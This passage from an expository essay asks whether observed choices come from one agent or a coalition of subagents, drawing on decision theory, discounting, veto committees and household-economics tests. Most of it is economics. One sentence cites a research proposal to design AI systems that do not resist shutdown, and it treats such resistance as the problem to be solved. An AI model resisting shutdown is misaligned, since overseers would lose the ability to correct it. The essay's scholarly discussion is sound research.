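| Disengaged | Repeats a rewarded choice but picks at random after an error | 64% |
| Exploration | Usually switches, whatever the last result | 56% |

All three are plausibly ways of looking for the same water. The algorithm labels them reward functions because it treats every lasting difference in behaviour as a difference in reward.

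*Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) replaces the fixed switching probabilities with a small neural network that keeps a memory of earlier steps. This makes it possible to model an animal that gives up only after many setbacks. In a simulation, each barrier the agent hit raised its probability of changing goal by 15 percentage points, up to 90%, and the network's estimates followed this increase.

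The researchers also fitted the model to data from the thirsty mice in the labyrinth and from robot arms that people controlled remotely. The table gives the average log-likelihood on held-out data, where a score closer to zero is better.

| Reward functions | Labyrinth | Robot arms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.87 | −2.52 |
| 2 | −0.76 | −1.81 |
| 3 | −0.65 | −1.43 |
| 4 | −0.59 | −1.17 |
| 5 | −0.55 | −0.97 |
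| 6 | −0.52 | −0.82 |

The score keeps improving as reward functions are added, so it does not determine how many to use. Sheng and colleagues chose three for the mice (water, home and exploration), partly because the gains became smaller after that. They chose four for the robot arms because with more than four the segments became too short to interpret. The steady improvement may also have a technical cause. In the labyrinth, the network's input at each step includes the action the mouse took at that step. If the researchers used the same input to calculate the scores, the network could pick a reward function to fit an action already in its input, and more reward functions would make this easier.

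The four states for the robot arms were approaching or leaving an object, grasping it, carrying it, and making small adjustments. These are stages of one task that a person was doing. An analyst who counted each reward function as an agent would find four agents, but the obvious explanation is a single operator with one plan.

Zhu and colleagues also argue that animals' goals change in steps, because their method predicted behaviour better than an earlier one in which rewards change smoothly. This comparison is less informative than the PsyTrack test, because in their simulations their method predicted better even when both methods used a single, unchanging reward function. Part of its advantage must therefore come from how it estimates rewards rather than from the switching.

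### One person with drifting parameters

*MARTER* (Birnbaum and Wan, 2020) extends the true-and-error model by letting one person's preferences drift between sessions. The person keeps the same decision rule, but a parameter of the rule changes, and each answer is also subject to random error.

In their main example, the person compares three gambles: A offers a 50% chance of $100, B a 58% chance of $92, and C a 66% chance of $84. With the settings that Birnbaum and Wan use, the value of a gamble that pays *x* dollars with probability *p*, and otherwise nothing, is

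$$U = \frac{2}{3}\, x\, \frac{p^{\gamma}}{p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}}$$

The parameter γ sets how strongly the person responds to differences in probability. A small change in γ is enough to reverse the whole ranking.

| γ | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 33.33 | 33.14 | 32.60 | A, B, C |
| 0.55 | 33.33 | 33.38 | 33.05 | B, A, C |
| 0.60 | 33.33 | 33.63 | 33.50 | B, C, A |
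| 0.65 | 33.33 | 33.87 | 33.94 | C, B, A |

An analyst who counted preference rankings would find four, although one person with one rule produced them all. The order in which the rankings appear is a clue to whether there is one agent or several. If γ changes gradually, the person has to pass through the middle rankings to get from the first to the last, whereas subagents with the first and last rankings could take over from each other directly.

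Birnbaum and Wan compare gradual drift with three alternatives, in which the person draws a new parameter for each session, draws one for each choice, or keeps the same one throughout and varies only through error. In two of their simulations, the same true preferences occur equally often and with the same error rates, but in one they change gradually and in the other the person draws them afresh for each session. The expected frequencies of answers within a session are identical, so we can tell the two apart only by comparing successive sessions.

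This model is also a hidden Markov model, with the true rankings as its states. Its general form allows any switch, including a direct jump from one ranking to its opposite. In that form, it makes the same predictions as a coalition whose subagents have those rankings and make the same errors. The single-agent account makes distinct predictions only if changes must be gradual. With four rankings, the general model has twelve switching probabilities to estimate, while Birnbaum and Wan's gradual version has two. If a long record contains only moves between neighbouring rankings, gradual drift explains this simply, whereas a coalition account would also have to explain why control always passes to the subagent with the most similar ranking. The priorities of Participant 134 in Birnbaum and Bahra's experiment, which passed through an intermediate ranking before they reversed, would also fit gradual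 drift.

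## Coalitions that decide jointly

Subagents who take turns make choices that vary from one to the next, but subagents who make every choice together may show no such variation. When the canteen's lovers of spicy and mild food added up their values, the totals for the spicy, medium and mild meals were 4, 5 and 3. These totals are themselves a utility function, and any coalition that maximises a fixed weighted sum of its members' utilities likewise looks like a single error-free agent. An analyst can hope to detect a joint coalition only if its weights shift, for example with time or the menu, or if it uses a rule other than a weighted sum.

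### Harsanyi's theorem

A fixed weighted sum might seem to be only one rule among many. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, proved that a coalition has no alternative if it meets a few conditions. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, restates them. The options include lotteries, which give each outcome with some probability. Every member ranks lotteries by expected utility, and so does the coalition. If every member is indifferent between two lotteries, the coalition is indifferent too. The coalition's utility function must then have the form

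$$U = \sum_i a_i u_i + b$$

where *u<sub>i</sub>* is the utility function of member *i*, and the weights *a<sub>i</sub>* and the number *b* are constants.

The result holds because expected utility is linear in the probabilities. By the condition on indifference, any shift in probabilities that leaves every member's expected utility unchanged also leaves the coalition's unchanged. A linear function that is zero whenever several other linear functions are all zero must be a weighted sum of them. Indifference alone would allow a negative weight, with the coalition working against one of its members. In the version that Mongin proves, no weight is negative if the coalition never ranks one option below another that all its members like no more than the first. Every weight is positive if, in addition, one member's strict preference decides the matter when nobody objects.

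Choices between lotteries give an analyst more information than choices between meals, but they don't help here. With totals of 4 for the spicy meal, 5 for the medium and 3 for the mild, the diner is indifferent between the spicy meal and a coin toss between the other two. A single agent with those utilities would be indifferent too, and so would two like-minded subagents who each value the meals at 2, 2.5 and 1.5.

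A coalition that cares about fairness violates the conditions. Suppose two members have different favourite meals, and each values their favourite at 1 and the other meal at 0. With equal weights, the sum is the same for either meal and for a coin toss between them. If the coalition strictly prefers the coin toss because it gives both members a chance, it does not maximise expected utility, and its choices differ from those of Harsanyi's coalition. But a single person may also prefer the coin toss, as some of the people who knowingly changed their answers in Agranov and Ortoleva's experiment may have done.

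### Pooling probabilities

Noise does not make the coalition's members easier to find. In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) represent each subagent by a probability distribution over outcomes. A subagent's utility for an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome. They chose this utility because training a language model raises the log probability it gives to its training text. If *P<sub>i</sub>* is the distribution of subagent *i*, and the weights *β<sub>i</sub>* add up to 1, the weighted sum of utilities corresponds to the "logarithmic pool".

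$$P(o) = \frac{1}{Z} \prod_i P_i(o)^{\beta_i}$$

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. The alternative is the linear pool, which averages the probabilities themselves. Lee and colleagues point out that linear pooling amounts to picking one subagent at random to dictate the outcome, which is rotating control.

Suppose two subagents have equal weight. One's odds for the spicy, medium and mild meals are 16 to 4 to 1, and the other's are 1 to 4 to 16.

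| | Spicy | Medium | Mild |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lover of spicy food | 76% | 19% | 5% |
| Lover of mild food | 5% | 19% | 76% |
| Taking turns | 40.5% | 19% | 40.5% |
| Logarithmic pool | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

If the subagents take turns, they can be distinguished from a diner who does not care what he eats because they choose medium meals less often. If they pool logarithmically, their strong tastes cancel exactly, and they choose each meal equally often from the full menu and from every smaller one. No choice frequencies can then distinguish them from the indifferent diner.

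Lee and colleagues prove that any distribution that gives every outcome some probability can be written as the logarithmic pool of any number of subagents, all different from one another and from the whole. With two subagents, the analyst can pick almost any distribution for one and then solve for the other so that the pool matches the original distribution. Even if an analyst has correctly identified several subagents, there are many ways to fill in the rest as long as at least two are missing.

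An analyst could admit only coalitions that benefit all their members. Lee and colleagues count a subagent as better off if the pool gives it a higher expected utility than its own distribution would. They prove that all members can gain under logarithmic pooling with three or more outcomes, but not under linear pooling or when there are only two outcomes. This restriction would exclude the pair in the table, because both lose, but it would not pick out a unique set of members. Whenever all members strictly gain, an analyst can change two of them slightly in opposite directions without changing the pool, and everyone still gains. Lee and colleagues also say that the parts in such a decomposition need not correspond to anything identifiable inside a trained network.

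### Members who disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the members agree on the probability of each outcome. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) shows that fixed weights can be wasteful when members disagree about these probabilities. In the paper's example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0, and neither cares what colour it is. Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green.

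If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives Alice the whole cake when it is red and Bob the whole cake when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this arrangement beforehand. No fixed weights can produce this arrangement. For the robot to give Alice all the red cake, 30 times her weight must be at least 20, so her weight must be at least two thirds. For it to give Bob all the green cake, his weight must also be at least two thirds, but the two weights add up to 1.

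The weights therefore have to change, and *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) derives the rule for a series of decisions. A coalition is efficient if no member can be made better off without making another worse off. Such a coalition judges each member's prospects by that member's own beliefs, and multiplies each member's weight by the probability that member had given to what the coalition then observed. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake turns out to be red, their weights are then in the ratio 0.9 to 0.1, and Alice gets the whole cake.

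In these decisions, the colour of the cake determines who eats it. If an analyst already knows that nobody involved cares about colour, this pattern is good evidence of a bet between two parties. Otherwise, the robot may serve a single agent who prefers Alice to have red cake and Bob to have green.

More generally, Critch and Russell prove that a policy is efficient for Alice and Bob exactly when it is the best policy for a single agent who is unsure which of two problems it faces. In one problem, Alice's beliefs are right and only her utility counts, and in the other the same is true for Bob. The agent's starting probabilities for the two problems are Alice's and Bob's starting weights. When the agent sees a red cake, it becomes 90% sure that it faces Alice's problem.

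This agent is unusual because what it wants depends on which problem it faces. Economists usually require a utility function that does not depend on the state of the world. Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian aggregation*, studied coalitions that respect unanimous preferences and have one set of probabilities and one utility function. He found that if the members' probabilities and utilities differ enough, such a coalition must follow some form of dictatorship or, under a stronger unanimity condition, cannot exist.

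### Members who differ in patience

Members of a coalition can agree on all the facts and still look irrational together. Suppose two members share every payment. The patient one multiplies a payment's value by 0.9 for each day of delay, so a payment two days away is worth 0.81 of its amount. The impatient one multiplies by 0.5. The coalition gives the two members equal weight, and today is day 0.

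| Payment | Patient member | Impatient member | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 today | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 12 tomorrow | 10.8 | 6 | 8.4 |
| 10 on day 10 | 3.49 | 0.01 | 1.75 |
| 12 on day 11 | 3.77 | 0.01 | 1.89 |

Given a choice between 10 on one day and 12 the next, the patient member always prefers to wait, and the impatient member never does. Together they take 10 today rather than 12 tomorrow, but plan to take 12 on day 11 rather than 10 on day 10. The impatient member hardly cares about payments ten days away, so the patient member decides. The coalition plans to wait for every such pair of payments from day 3 onwards. Being more impatient about the near future than about the distant future is called present bias.

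Jackson and Yariv prove in *Collective Dynamic Choice* (2011; journal version 2015) that present bias follows whenever a coalition maximises a weighted sum of its members' utilities and at least two members with positive weight discount at different rates. Their main theorem also covers other rules. A coalition with a smooth utility function that respects unanimity, and whose ranking of payments does not change when all of them are delayed by a day, must discount at the rate of one of its members. If all the members have different rates, that member is a dictator.

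A compromise rate fails because it can make the coalition reject a change that every member wants. Suppose the coalition above multiplies value by 0.7 for each day of delay, and a change would bring 47 more today, 140 less tomorrow and 100 more the day after. The change is worth 47 − 126 + 81 = 2 to the patient member and 47 − 70 + 25 = 2 to the impatient one. At the compromise rate it is worth 47 − 98 + 49 = −2, so the coalition rejects it. For the patient member, the third day's gain makes up for most of the second day's loss, and today's gain covers the rest. The impatient member wants the change mainly for today's gain.

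Voting doesn't help. Jackson and Yariv give an example with three members whose discount factors are 0, ½ and 1. The first cares only about today, and the third cares equally about every day. The members start with equal payments on three days and vote on two possible changes.

| Change to the payments | Discounts by 0 | Discounts by ½ | Discounts by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| +1, −6, +6 | 1 | −0.5 | 1 |
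| +2, −6, +3 | 2 | −0.25 | −1 |

A majority prefers the change in the second row to no change, and a majority prefers the change in the third row to the one in the second. But a majority prefers no change to the change in the third row. This committee's choices form the same cycle every time, unlike those of subagents who take turns. An analyst who found this cycle in block after block of Birnbaum's test would conclude that the person's preferences were not transitive, although each member's are.

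In *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*, Jackson and Yariv (2014) asked people to choose on behalf of others whose discount rates differed. They controlled those rates by using coloured tokens instead of delays. For someone with a rate of 0.9, a blue token was worth 1 cent, a red one 0.9 and a grey one 0.81, as if the red and grey tokens were payments one and two periods away. Three quarters of the choosers showed present bias, and fewer than 2% were time consistent. About a third acted as if they maximised the total, while the rest also gave some weight to equality.

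Nobody had to wait, so the choosers' own impatience cannot explain the result. The experiment is good evidence that combining patient and impatient interests creates present bias in practice as well as in theory. It does not show that people with present bias about their own money have several subagents. It also tests only choices between near and distant payments, and a single agent can make the same choices.

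### One agent facing an unknown risk

Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, considers an agent who discounts a future reward only because it may never arrive. If the risk of losing the reward is the same every day and the agent knows that risk, each day of delay reduces the reward's value by the same proportion. An agent who does not know the risk should average over the possible risks.

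Suppose the agent thinks a promised payment survives each day with probability either 0.9 or 0.5, and considers the two equally likely. Then 12 tomorrow is worth 12 × (0.9 + 0.5)/2 = 8.4 to the agent, the same as to the coalition. Their values match for every other date too, so they make the same choices and plans today. The match also holds for larger coalitions. Jackson and Yariv show that if members' discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a payment *t* days away is worth 1/(1 + *t*) of its amount, which is called hyperbolic discounting. An agent who considers all daily survival probabilities between 0 and 1 equally likely discounts in the same way.

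The accounts predict different choices on day 10 if the payments promised on day 0 are still available. By then the agent is 99.7% sure that the risk is low, because a promise with a daily survival rate of 0.5 would last ten days less than once in a thousand times. Waiting for 12 is now worth about 10.8 to the agent, so it keeps to the plan. If the coalition gives its members equal weight again, it faces the same choice as on day 0 and takes the 10.

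The question on day 10 has to be about the original promise. If the experimenter makes a new promise with its own unknown risk, the agent has learned nothing about that risk and will take the 10, as the coalition would. Another test would be to guarantee the payments, because the agent would then wait from the start, while members who are truly impatient would not change their choice.

Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, argue that the coalition's reversal comes from renewing the weights and not from combining different members. They prove that a coalition that maximises a weighted sum keeps to its plans if and only if the weight of member *i* on day *τ* is

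$$w_i(\tau) = \frac{w_i(0)\,\beta_i^{\tau}}{\sum_j w_j(0)\,\beta_j^{\tau}}$$

where *β<sub>i</sub>* is the member's discount factor. By day 10, the patient member's weight has risen from 50% to 99.7%. This is the same number as the single agent's confidence that the risk is low, because the formula is the same as the one for updating beliefs. A coalition that changes its weights in this way is indistinguishable from the learning agent on every day.

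A single agent can also reverse. It only has to value payments by the average discount curve and start counting afresh each morning.

| | 10 today or 12 tomorrow | Plan for day 10 or 11 | Choice on day 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition that renews equal weights | 10 | 12 | 10 |
| Coalition that keeps to its plan | 10 | 12 | 12 |
| Agent learning about a risk | 10 | 12 | 12 |
| Agent with present bias | 10 | 12 | 10 |

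A reversal therefore rules out the learning agent but not all single agents, and keeping to the plan rules out only coalitions that renew their weights. Whether to expect a coalition to renew its weights depends on its members. Millner and Heal describe twin sisters, one impatient and one patient, who each inherit half of a fortune at 60. Ten years later, the impatient sister has spent much more of her share. A planner who renewed the equal weights would want to divide the remaining money again, at the patient sister's expense. Millner and Heal find renewing the weights hard to justify within a group, though more plausible between generations, and they object that tests on real households treat it as part of time consistency. Subagents within one person cannot keep separate bank accounts, so it is less clear that their original shares would last.

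### Committees with a veto

Some coalitions act only when everyone agrees. *Why Subagents?*, a 2019 essay by John Wentworth, describes a committee choosing a pizza. One member cares only about having pepperoni, and the other only about having mushrooms. If they have a pepperoni pizza, the first member vetoes swapping it for a mushroom pizza, and if they have a mushroom pizza, the second vetoes the reverse swap. They would trade either pizza for one with both toppings.

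No utility function fits these choices. The committee refuses to swap pepperoni for mushroom or mushroom for pepperoni, so it neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them. Yet nobody can exploit it by charging fees for a series of trades that returns it to the option it started with. Preferences that leave some pairs of options unranked are called incomplete. Wentworth argues that a committee with vetoes can represent any incomplete preferences over finitely many options, provided they contain no cycles. Each member ranks the options, and the committee accepts a swap only if no member ranks the new option lower. The "order dimension" of the preferences is the smallest number of members needed to represent them, which is two for the pizzas.

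This is the number of members that would be enough to explain the choices, like Kalai and colleagues' count of orderings. The choices do not show that the agent has any members, because a single person might refuse the same swaps out of dislike for change, or because they cannot decide between pepperoni and mushroom and stick with what is on the table.

Offering money does not separate the explanations. Suppose the pepperoni lover values pepperoni at $3, the mushroom lover values mushrooms at $2, and both benefit from any payment. The committee will give up pepperoni for mushroom if someone adds $3, and will swap back for $2. More generally, if the two members would lose *d*<sub>1</sub> and *d*<sub>2</sub> from a swap (a gain counts as negative), the committee demands the larger of the two, which is

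$$\max(d_1, d_2) = \frac{d_1 + d_2}{2} + \frac{|d_1 - d_2|}{2}$$

A single agent would demand the same sum if its utility were the average of the members' utilities and it disliked switching by half the amount they disagree. For the two pizzas, that agent prefers pepperoni by 50 cents and dislikes switching by $2.50. If its dislike of switching is the same for every swap, the analyst can rule out this agent by offering other pizzas, because a committee resists only the swaps its members disagree about. But a single person who finds some comparisons harder than others would also resist some swaps more than others.

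Wentworth changed his mind in 2023. *Why Not Subagents?* argues that a committee with vetoes has a reason to give them up. Suppose David values mushroom, pepperoni and anchovy pizzas at 1, 2 and 3, and John values them at 2, 3 and 1. John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni, although both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. Say they are equally likely to have a mushroom pizza and be offered anchovy, or to have an anchovy pizza and be offered pepperoni. With the vetoes, they keep the pizza they have, which is worth an average of 2 to David and 1.5 to John. If both give up their vetoes beforehand, they make the swap, and the pizza they end up with is worth an average of 2.5 to David and 2 to John.

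When the two offers are not equally common, the members can draw lots to decide who gives up a veto, with odds that keep the overall chance of anchovy unchanged. The only effect of the agreement is then to replace some mushroom pizzas with pepperoni ones. The essay argues that members will keep making such agreements until none is left, at which point the committee has a complete ranking and behaves like a single utility maximiser. If so, an analyst will see refusals in both directions only in committees that have not finished bargaining. The essay lists some weak points in its argument: the members plan ahead when they make the agreement but not when they trade, the value of a pizza may change as offers run out, and members who expect different offers may not find odds that suit both.

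This conclusion matters for Elliot Thornley's proposal to use incomplete preferences to design AI systems that do not resist being shut down, because the design works only if the preferences stay incomplete.

Defenders of stable incomplete preferences reply that the vetoes cause the loss, not the missing ranking. An agent with no preference between two pizzas can accept a dollar to swap one for the other, and another dollar to swap back. It ends up $2 richer and still has no preference between them. These two offers also provide a partial test. A committee whose members each value their preferred topping at more than a dollar would refuse both, so accepting both is evidence against such a committee. Refusing both is not evidence against a single agent.

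The members may also fail to agree. If John gives up his veto and David keeps his, they always end up with anchovy, which is worth 3 to David and 1 to John. If David gives up his veto and John keeps his, David's average falls to 1.5 and John's rises to 2.5. Each does better by keeping his own veto whatever the other does, so without a binding contract both may keep theirs.

Another reply is that some refusals to trade are worth keeping. Before having children, a parent might have been equally happy with any of several possible children. Once one of them exists, the parent would not exchange that child for another, whatever was offered, and would not want to have agreed to do so. A complete ranking that ignored the past would leave out something the parent values. An analyst could describe the parent as a single agent whose preferences depend on history, rather than as a committee.

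### A known rule and an unknown number of selves

Even an analyst who knows exactly how a coalition's members combine their wishes typically cannot rule out any pattern of choices unless the number of members is limited. Ambrus and Rozen (2015) show this in *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models*.

This result concerns rules that depend on the menu. If the rule is a weighted sum with fixed weights, adding selves never produces an inconsistent choice, because the sum is itself a utility function. Many models in psychology and marketing instead give a self more influence on menus where it has more at stake. For example, a rule might multiply each self's utilities by the gap between its best and worst options on the menu, then add the results across selves.

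| | Spicy | Medium | Mild |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main self | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Added self A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Added self B | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Added self C | 5 | 5 | 0 |

On the full menu, the gaps are 1, 4, 4 and 5, and the totals for the spicy, medium and mild meals are 30, 29.5 and 32, so the diner eats the mild meal. On any menu of two, the three added selves cancel out. Between spicy and mild, for example, A and B favour the mild meal by 16 and 9, while C favours the spicy meal by 25. The main self therefore decides, and it ranks the mild meal last. As a result, the diner rejects the mild meal when it is paired with either alternative, but chooses it when all three meals are available.

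The added selves change the choice on one menu without affecting the others. If an analyst can find such a group for every menu where the diner departs from the main self's ranking, a large enough coalition using the rule can explain any record of choices from a finite list of options, because such a list has finitely many menus. Ambrus and Rozen prove that groups of limited size are enough for a broad class of rules. In the 2012 version of their paper, they show that each inconsistency requires at most five selves, apart from exceptional cases, if the rule does not depend on the units in which each self measures utility.

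A coalition of *n* selves can account for any record with up to about *n*/5 inconsistencies, and possibly some with more, so a high cap on the number of selves rules out very little. Ambrus and Rozen conclude that researchers need reliable information about that number from some other source.

Economists who study self-control often fix the number of selves in advance. Borah and Garg (2021), in *Self control and behavioral choices*, assume exactly two selves with fixed roles. A "should-self" removes the options it considers worst, and a "want-self" takes its favourite from the rest. These assumptions let them work out which patterns of choice fit the model, and how far those choices determine each self's preferences and the options removed. The number of selves is still an assumption, whereas an analyst who studies a married couple can observe that there are two people.

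## Household spending, where the number of people is known

The number of adults in a household can be checked, unlike the number of subagents in the canteen's diner. Economists can therefore run their tests on people who live alone and on couples, and see whether the results differ. An ideal test would find one set of preferences in each person who lives alone and two in each couple.

Economists call the model with one agent per household "unitary" and the model with several members "collective". The collective model assumes that each member has stable preferences and that the members choose efficiently, so that no affordable alternative would help one of them without harming another. It does not specify how they reach agreement. In effect, they maximise a weighted sum of their utilities, and the weights measure each member's bargaining power. If the weights never change, the household is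 a fixed-weight coalition and its choices look like those of one agent. Researchers therefore test for signs that the weights have changed.

### How one person and two people respond to prices

Let *x<sub>i</sub>* be the quantity of good *i* that a household buys, *p<sub>j</sub>* the price of good *j*, and *m* the household's total spending. A price rise makes the household poorer as well as changing which goods are good value, so economists add back the effect of the lost income. The adjusted response is

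$$S_{ij} = \frac{\partial x_i}{\partial p_j} + x_j \frac{\partial x_i}{\partial m}$$

For a single agent, the table of these responses, called the Slutsky matrix, is symmetric. Once we adjust for income, a one-cent rise in the price of tea must change coffee purchases by the same amount as a one-cent rise in the price of coffee changes tea purchases. This is because both amounts equal the same second derivative of one function, the least cost of reaching a given level of utility.

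Browning and Chiappori (1998), in *Efficient Intra-Household Allocations*, worked out what replaces symmetry when two people bargain efficiently. Let *μ* be the first person's weight. While *μ* stays fixed, the couple acts as one agent and has a symmetric matrix Σ. But a change in prices may also shift *μ*. If dearer tea weakens the tea drinker's bargaining position, for example, the couple will buy less of everything the tea drinker likes. The full matrix is therefore

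$$S = \Sigma + u v^{\top}$$

where *u<sub>i</sub>* is the change in purchases of good *i* when *μ* rises, and *v<sub>j</sub>* is the change in *μ* when the price of good *j* rises, again adjusted for income. The extra term has rank one, which means that all its columns are multiples of the same list *u*. Whichever price changes, bargaining power can only move purchases along this one direction.

An analyst can test this by subtracting the transpose of *S* from *S*. The symmetric part cancels, and what remains has rank zero for one agent and at most two for a couple. With four goods or fewer, every household meets the couple's condition, because the rank of such a matrix is always even and, with *n* goods, is at most *n* − 1 when the household spends exactly its budget. The analyst therefore needs at least five goods to detect a violation. Each further member adds another weight, which raises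 the permitted rank by two, so testing for three members takes seven goods. If the members bargain efficiently, the rank gives a minimum for how many of them there are.

Browning and Chiappori applied these tests to single people and couples in a series of Canadian household budget surveys. They rejected symmetry for couples but not for singles, and did not reject the two-person condition for couples. We would hope to see this pattern if the tests work.

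But the result depends on strong assumptions. The surveys covered different households in different years, so Browning and Chiappori had to combine the purchases of many couples to estimate how a couple responds to prices. They also had to choose a formula for demand, and the wrong formula could create an asymmetry that no actual couple has.

### Purchases that one buyer could not have made

Cherchye, De Rock and Vermeulen (2007), in *The Collective Model of Household Consumption*, derived a test that uses only the prices a household faced and the quantities it bought, without such a formula. Suppose a couple buys ten packets of one drink every week, always the most expensive one.

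| Week | Price of tea | Price of coffee | Price of cocoa | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3 | $1 | $1 | 10 packets of tea |
| 2 | $1 | $3 | $1 | 10 packets of coffee |
| 3 | $1 | $1 | $3 | 10 packets of cocoa |

The couple spends $30 each week. They bought tea in week 1 and coffee in week 2, though each time ten packets of the other drink would have cost only $10, leaving $20 to spare. No single buyer with a fixed preference ordering who prefers more to less would make both choices. Two buyers could, if one prefers tea and chose in week 1, and the other prefers coffee and chose in week 2.

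Two buyers cannot explain all three weeks, though. Each did best in one week, so at least one week was not the best for either. In that week they could have bought the drinks from both of their best weeks for $20 or less, and both would have been better off with money left over, so the actual purchase was inefficient. Three buyers could explain the record, because each could have had one week. A supplement to the 2007 paper extends the conditions to households of any size.

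Cherchye and colleagues prove that their test can reject the hypothesis of two efficient buyers only if there are at least three goods and three purchases. They allow for goods that the couple share and for partners who enjoy each other's consumption, but not for partners who are harmed by it. Smoking is an obvious example of such harm, although a non-smoker may care enough about the smoker's enjoyment to outweigh it.

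They also show that a record always passes if the analyst can divide the purchases into two groups, each consistent with a single buyer. They call this "situation-dependent dictatorship", which is rotating control with two subagents and no errors. Passing the test is therefore no evidence that a couple bargained over each purchase, because they may have taken turns deciding.

### Russian singles and couples

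*Opening the Black Box of Intrahousehold Decision Making* (Cherchye, De Rock and Vermeulen, 2009) applied the test to Russian survey data from 1994 to 2003, using a sample of 108 single people and 148 couples, all in work and with nobody else in the household. The survey recorded each household's purchases of 21 kinds of goods on eight occasions. Unlike the Danish milk data, these records allowed a separate test of each household, so differences in taste between households could not cause a failure.

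| | Failed the one-buyer test | Failed the two-buyer test |
|---|---|---|
| 108 singles | 0 | Same as the one-buyer test |
| 148 couples | 31 (21%) | 0 |

The one-buyer test searches for loops of preference, as Houtman and Maks do. It never classified a single person as several people, but it classified 117 of the 148 couples as one person. Those couples may have had similar tastes or stable bargaining power, or prices may not have varied in a way that could reveal a conflict.

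In seven of the couples who failed, the first two occasions fit one preference ordering and the last six fit another. Cherchye and colleagues suggest that bargaining power shifted. A single buyer whose tastes changed once would leave the same record, but they argue against this explanation because none of the singles showed signs of changing tastes over the same years.

### How often random purchases pass

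All 148 couples passed the two-buyer test, but this means little if almost any record would pass. An earlier working version, *Opening the Black Box of Intra-Household Decision-Making* (Cherchye, De Rock and Vermeulen, 2005), measured the test's power, which is its chance of catching purchases that follow no preferences. For each couple, the researchers generated 1,000 random records that used the couple's real budgets and prices and left out each good about as often as the couple did.

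They also tested a range of models between one buyer and two. Each model sets a minimum share of the couple's spending for each partner. On each occasion, the analyst assigns one partner the minimum share and the other the maximum, scales their purchases to match, and checks that each partner's record has no loops. If the minimum is 50%, the shares never change and the model is equivalent to a single buyer. If it is zero, one partner does all the spending on each occasion.

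| Minimum share for each partner | Couples who failed | Random records that failed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (one buyer) | 31 | 12.64% |
| 49.5% | 19 | 8.41% |
| 47% | 5 | 2.81% |
| 45% | 1 | 1.70% |
| 40% | 0 | 0.75% |
| 0% (taking turns) | 0 | 0.05% |

The last row shows that we would expect only about 0.07 failures among 148 couples who bought at random. The general two-buyer test is less strict than the model in that row, so we would expect even fewer failures on it. The couples' perfect score is therefore almost no evidence that each couple consisted of two efficient bargainers, since it would have been nearly as likely if they had bought at random.

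Cherchye and colleagues give more weight to another measure, the share of simulated samples in which at least one couple fails. They put this at 99.7% for the model in the last row and conclude that the test is powerful for the sample as a whole. But that figure is incompatible with an average of 0.07 failing couples per sample, which would mean that at most about 7% of samples contain a failure. The figure for individual couples fits the steady decline down the column, and it is the relevant one for an analyst with only one chooser to study.

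The first row is more informative, so the evidence against one buyer is much stronger than the evidence for two. The real couples failed the one-buyer test more often than random shoppers would have, so at least some of them are poorly described as a single buyer. None of the 108 singles failed, though we would expect about 14 failures if random purchases by the singles would also have failed about 13% of the time.

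### Errors in the record

Recording errors can also make a consistent buyer fail. We can estimate from the table how large the errors would have to be. Suppose a couple passes when the partners' shares alternate between 49.5% and 50.5%. The same purchases would fit a single buyer if each recorded basket were 1% too large or too small, in the right pattern. Errors of that size could explain 12 of the 31 failures, and errors of 10% could explain 30. Each survey round covered only one week's consumption, so errors of 10% would not be surprising.

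However, the singles answered the same survey, and errors of the same size should have made some of them fail too. Errors alone are therefore unlikely to explain the difference, unless the singles' budgets and prices gave them fewer opportunities to be inconsistent.

*Stochastic Revealed Preferences with Measurement Error* (2018) develops tests that allow for such errors. One applies to a model of couples in which each partner discounts the future at a constant rate and has constant bargaining power. As in Jackson and Yariv's theorem, such a couple may not keep to its plans even though each partner alone would. The test did not reject this model. Allowing for errors makes a rejection more convincing, but it also makes it easier for a model to pass.

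### Goods with one user and money with one recipient

Household surveys sometimes record who used what, which makes the two-buyer test much stricter. Suppose we know that the couple in the example divided every purchase equally, and that each partner cared only about his or her own drinks. In week 1 each drank five packets of tea when coffee cost a third as much, and in week 2 each drank five packets of coffee when tea cost a third as much. Each partner's choices are then inconsistent, so we can reject two efficient buyers with only two weeks of data on two goods. If one partner drank all the tea and the other all the coffee, the purchases would still fit two buyers. Men's and women's clothing are examples of goods with one user. Cherchye, De Rock and Vermeulen include information about who consumed which quantities in their review of these methods.

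Another kind of evidence comes from what economists call distribution factors, which shift bargaining power without changing tastes or the total budget. An example is whether the government pays a benefit to the husband or the wife. If the household were a single agent with one budget, who receives the benefit should make no difference. Many studies have found that the source of a household's income does affect what it buys.

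This result counts against a single agent, but it does not by itself support efficient bargaining between two. For that, the analyst needs at least two distribution factors. Because both affect purchases only through the weight *μ*, the effect of factor *z<sub>k</sub>* on good *i* is

$$\frac{\partial x_i}{\partial z_k} = \frac{\partial x_i}{\partial \mu}\,\frac{\partial \mu}{\partial z_k}$$

If we divide the effect of one factor by the effect of another, the first term on the right cancels, so the ratio must be the same for every good. Suppose that paying the benefit to the wife raises spending on her clothes by $2 a week and lowers spending on tobacco by $1. If a change in divorce law raises spending on her clothes by $4, it must lower spending on tobacco by $2. A fall of $3 would mean that the law affected something besides the balance of power between two people, or that they did not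 bargain efficiently. A third member would add a second weight, and the ratios could then differ between goods.

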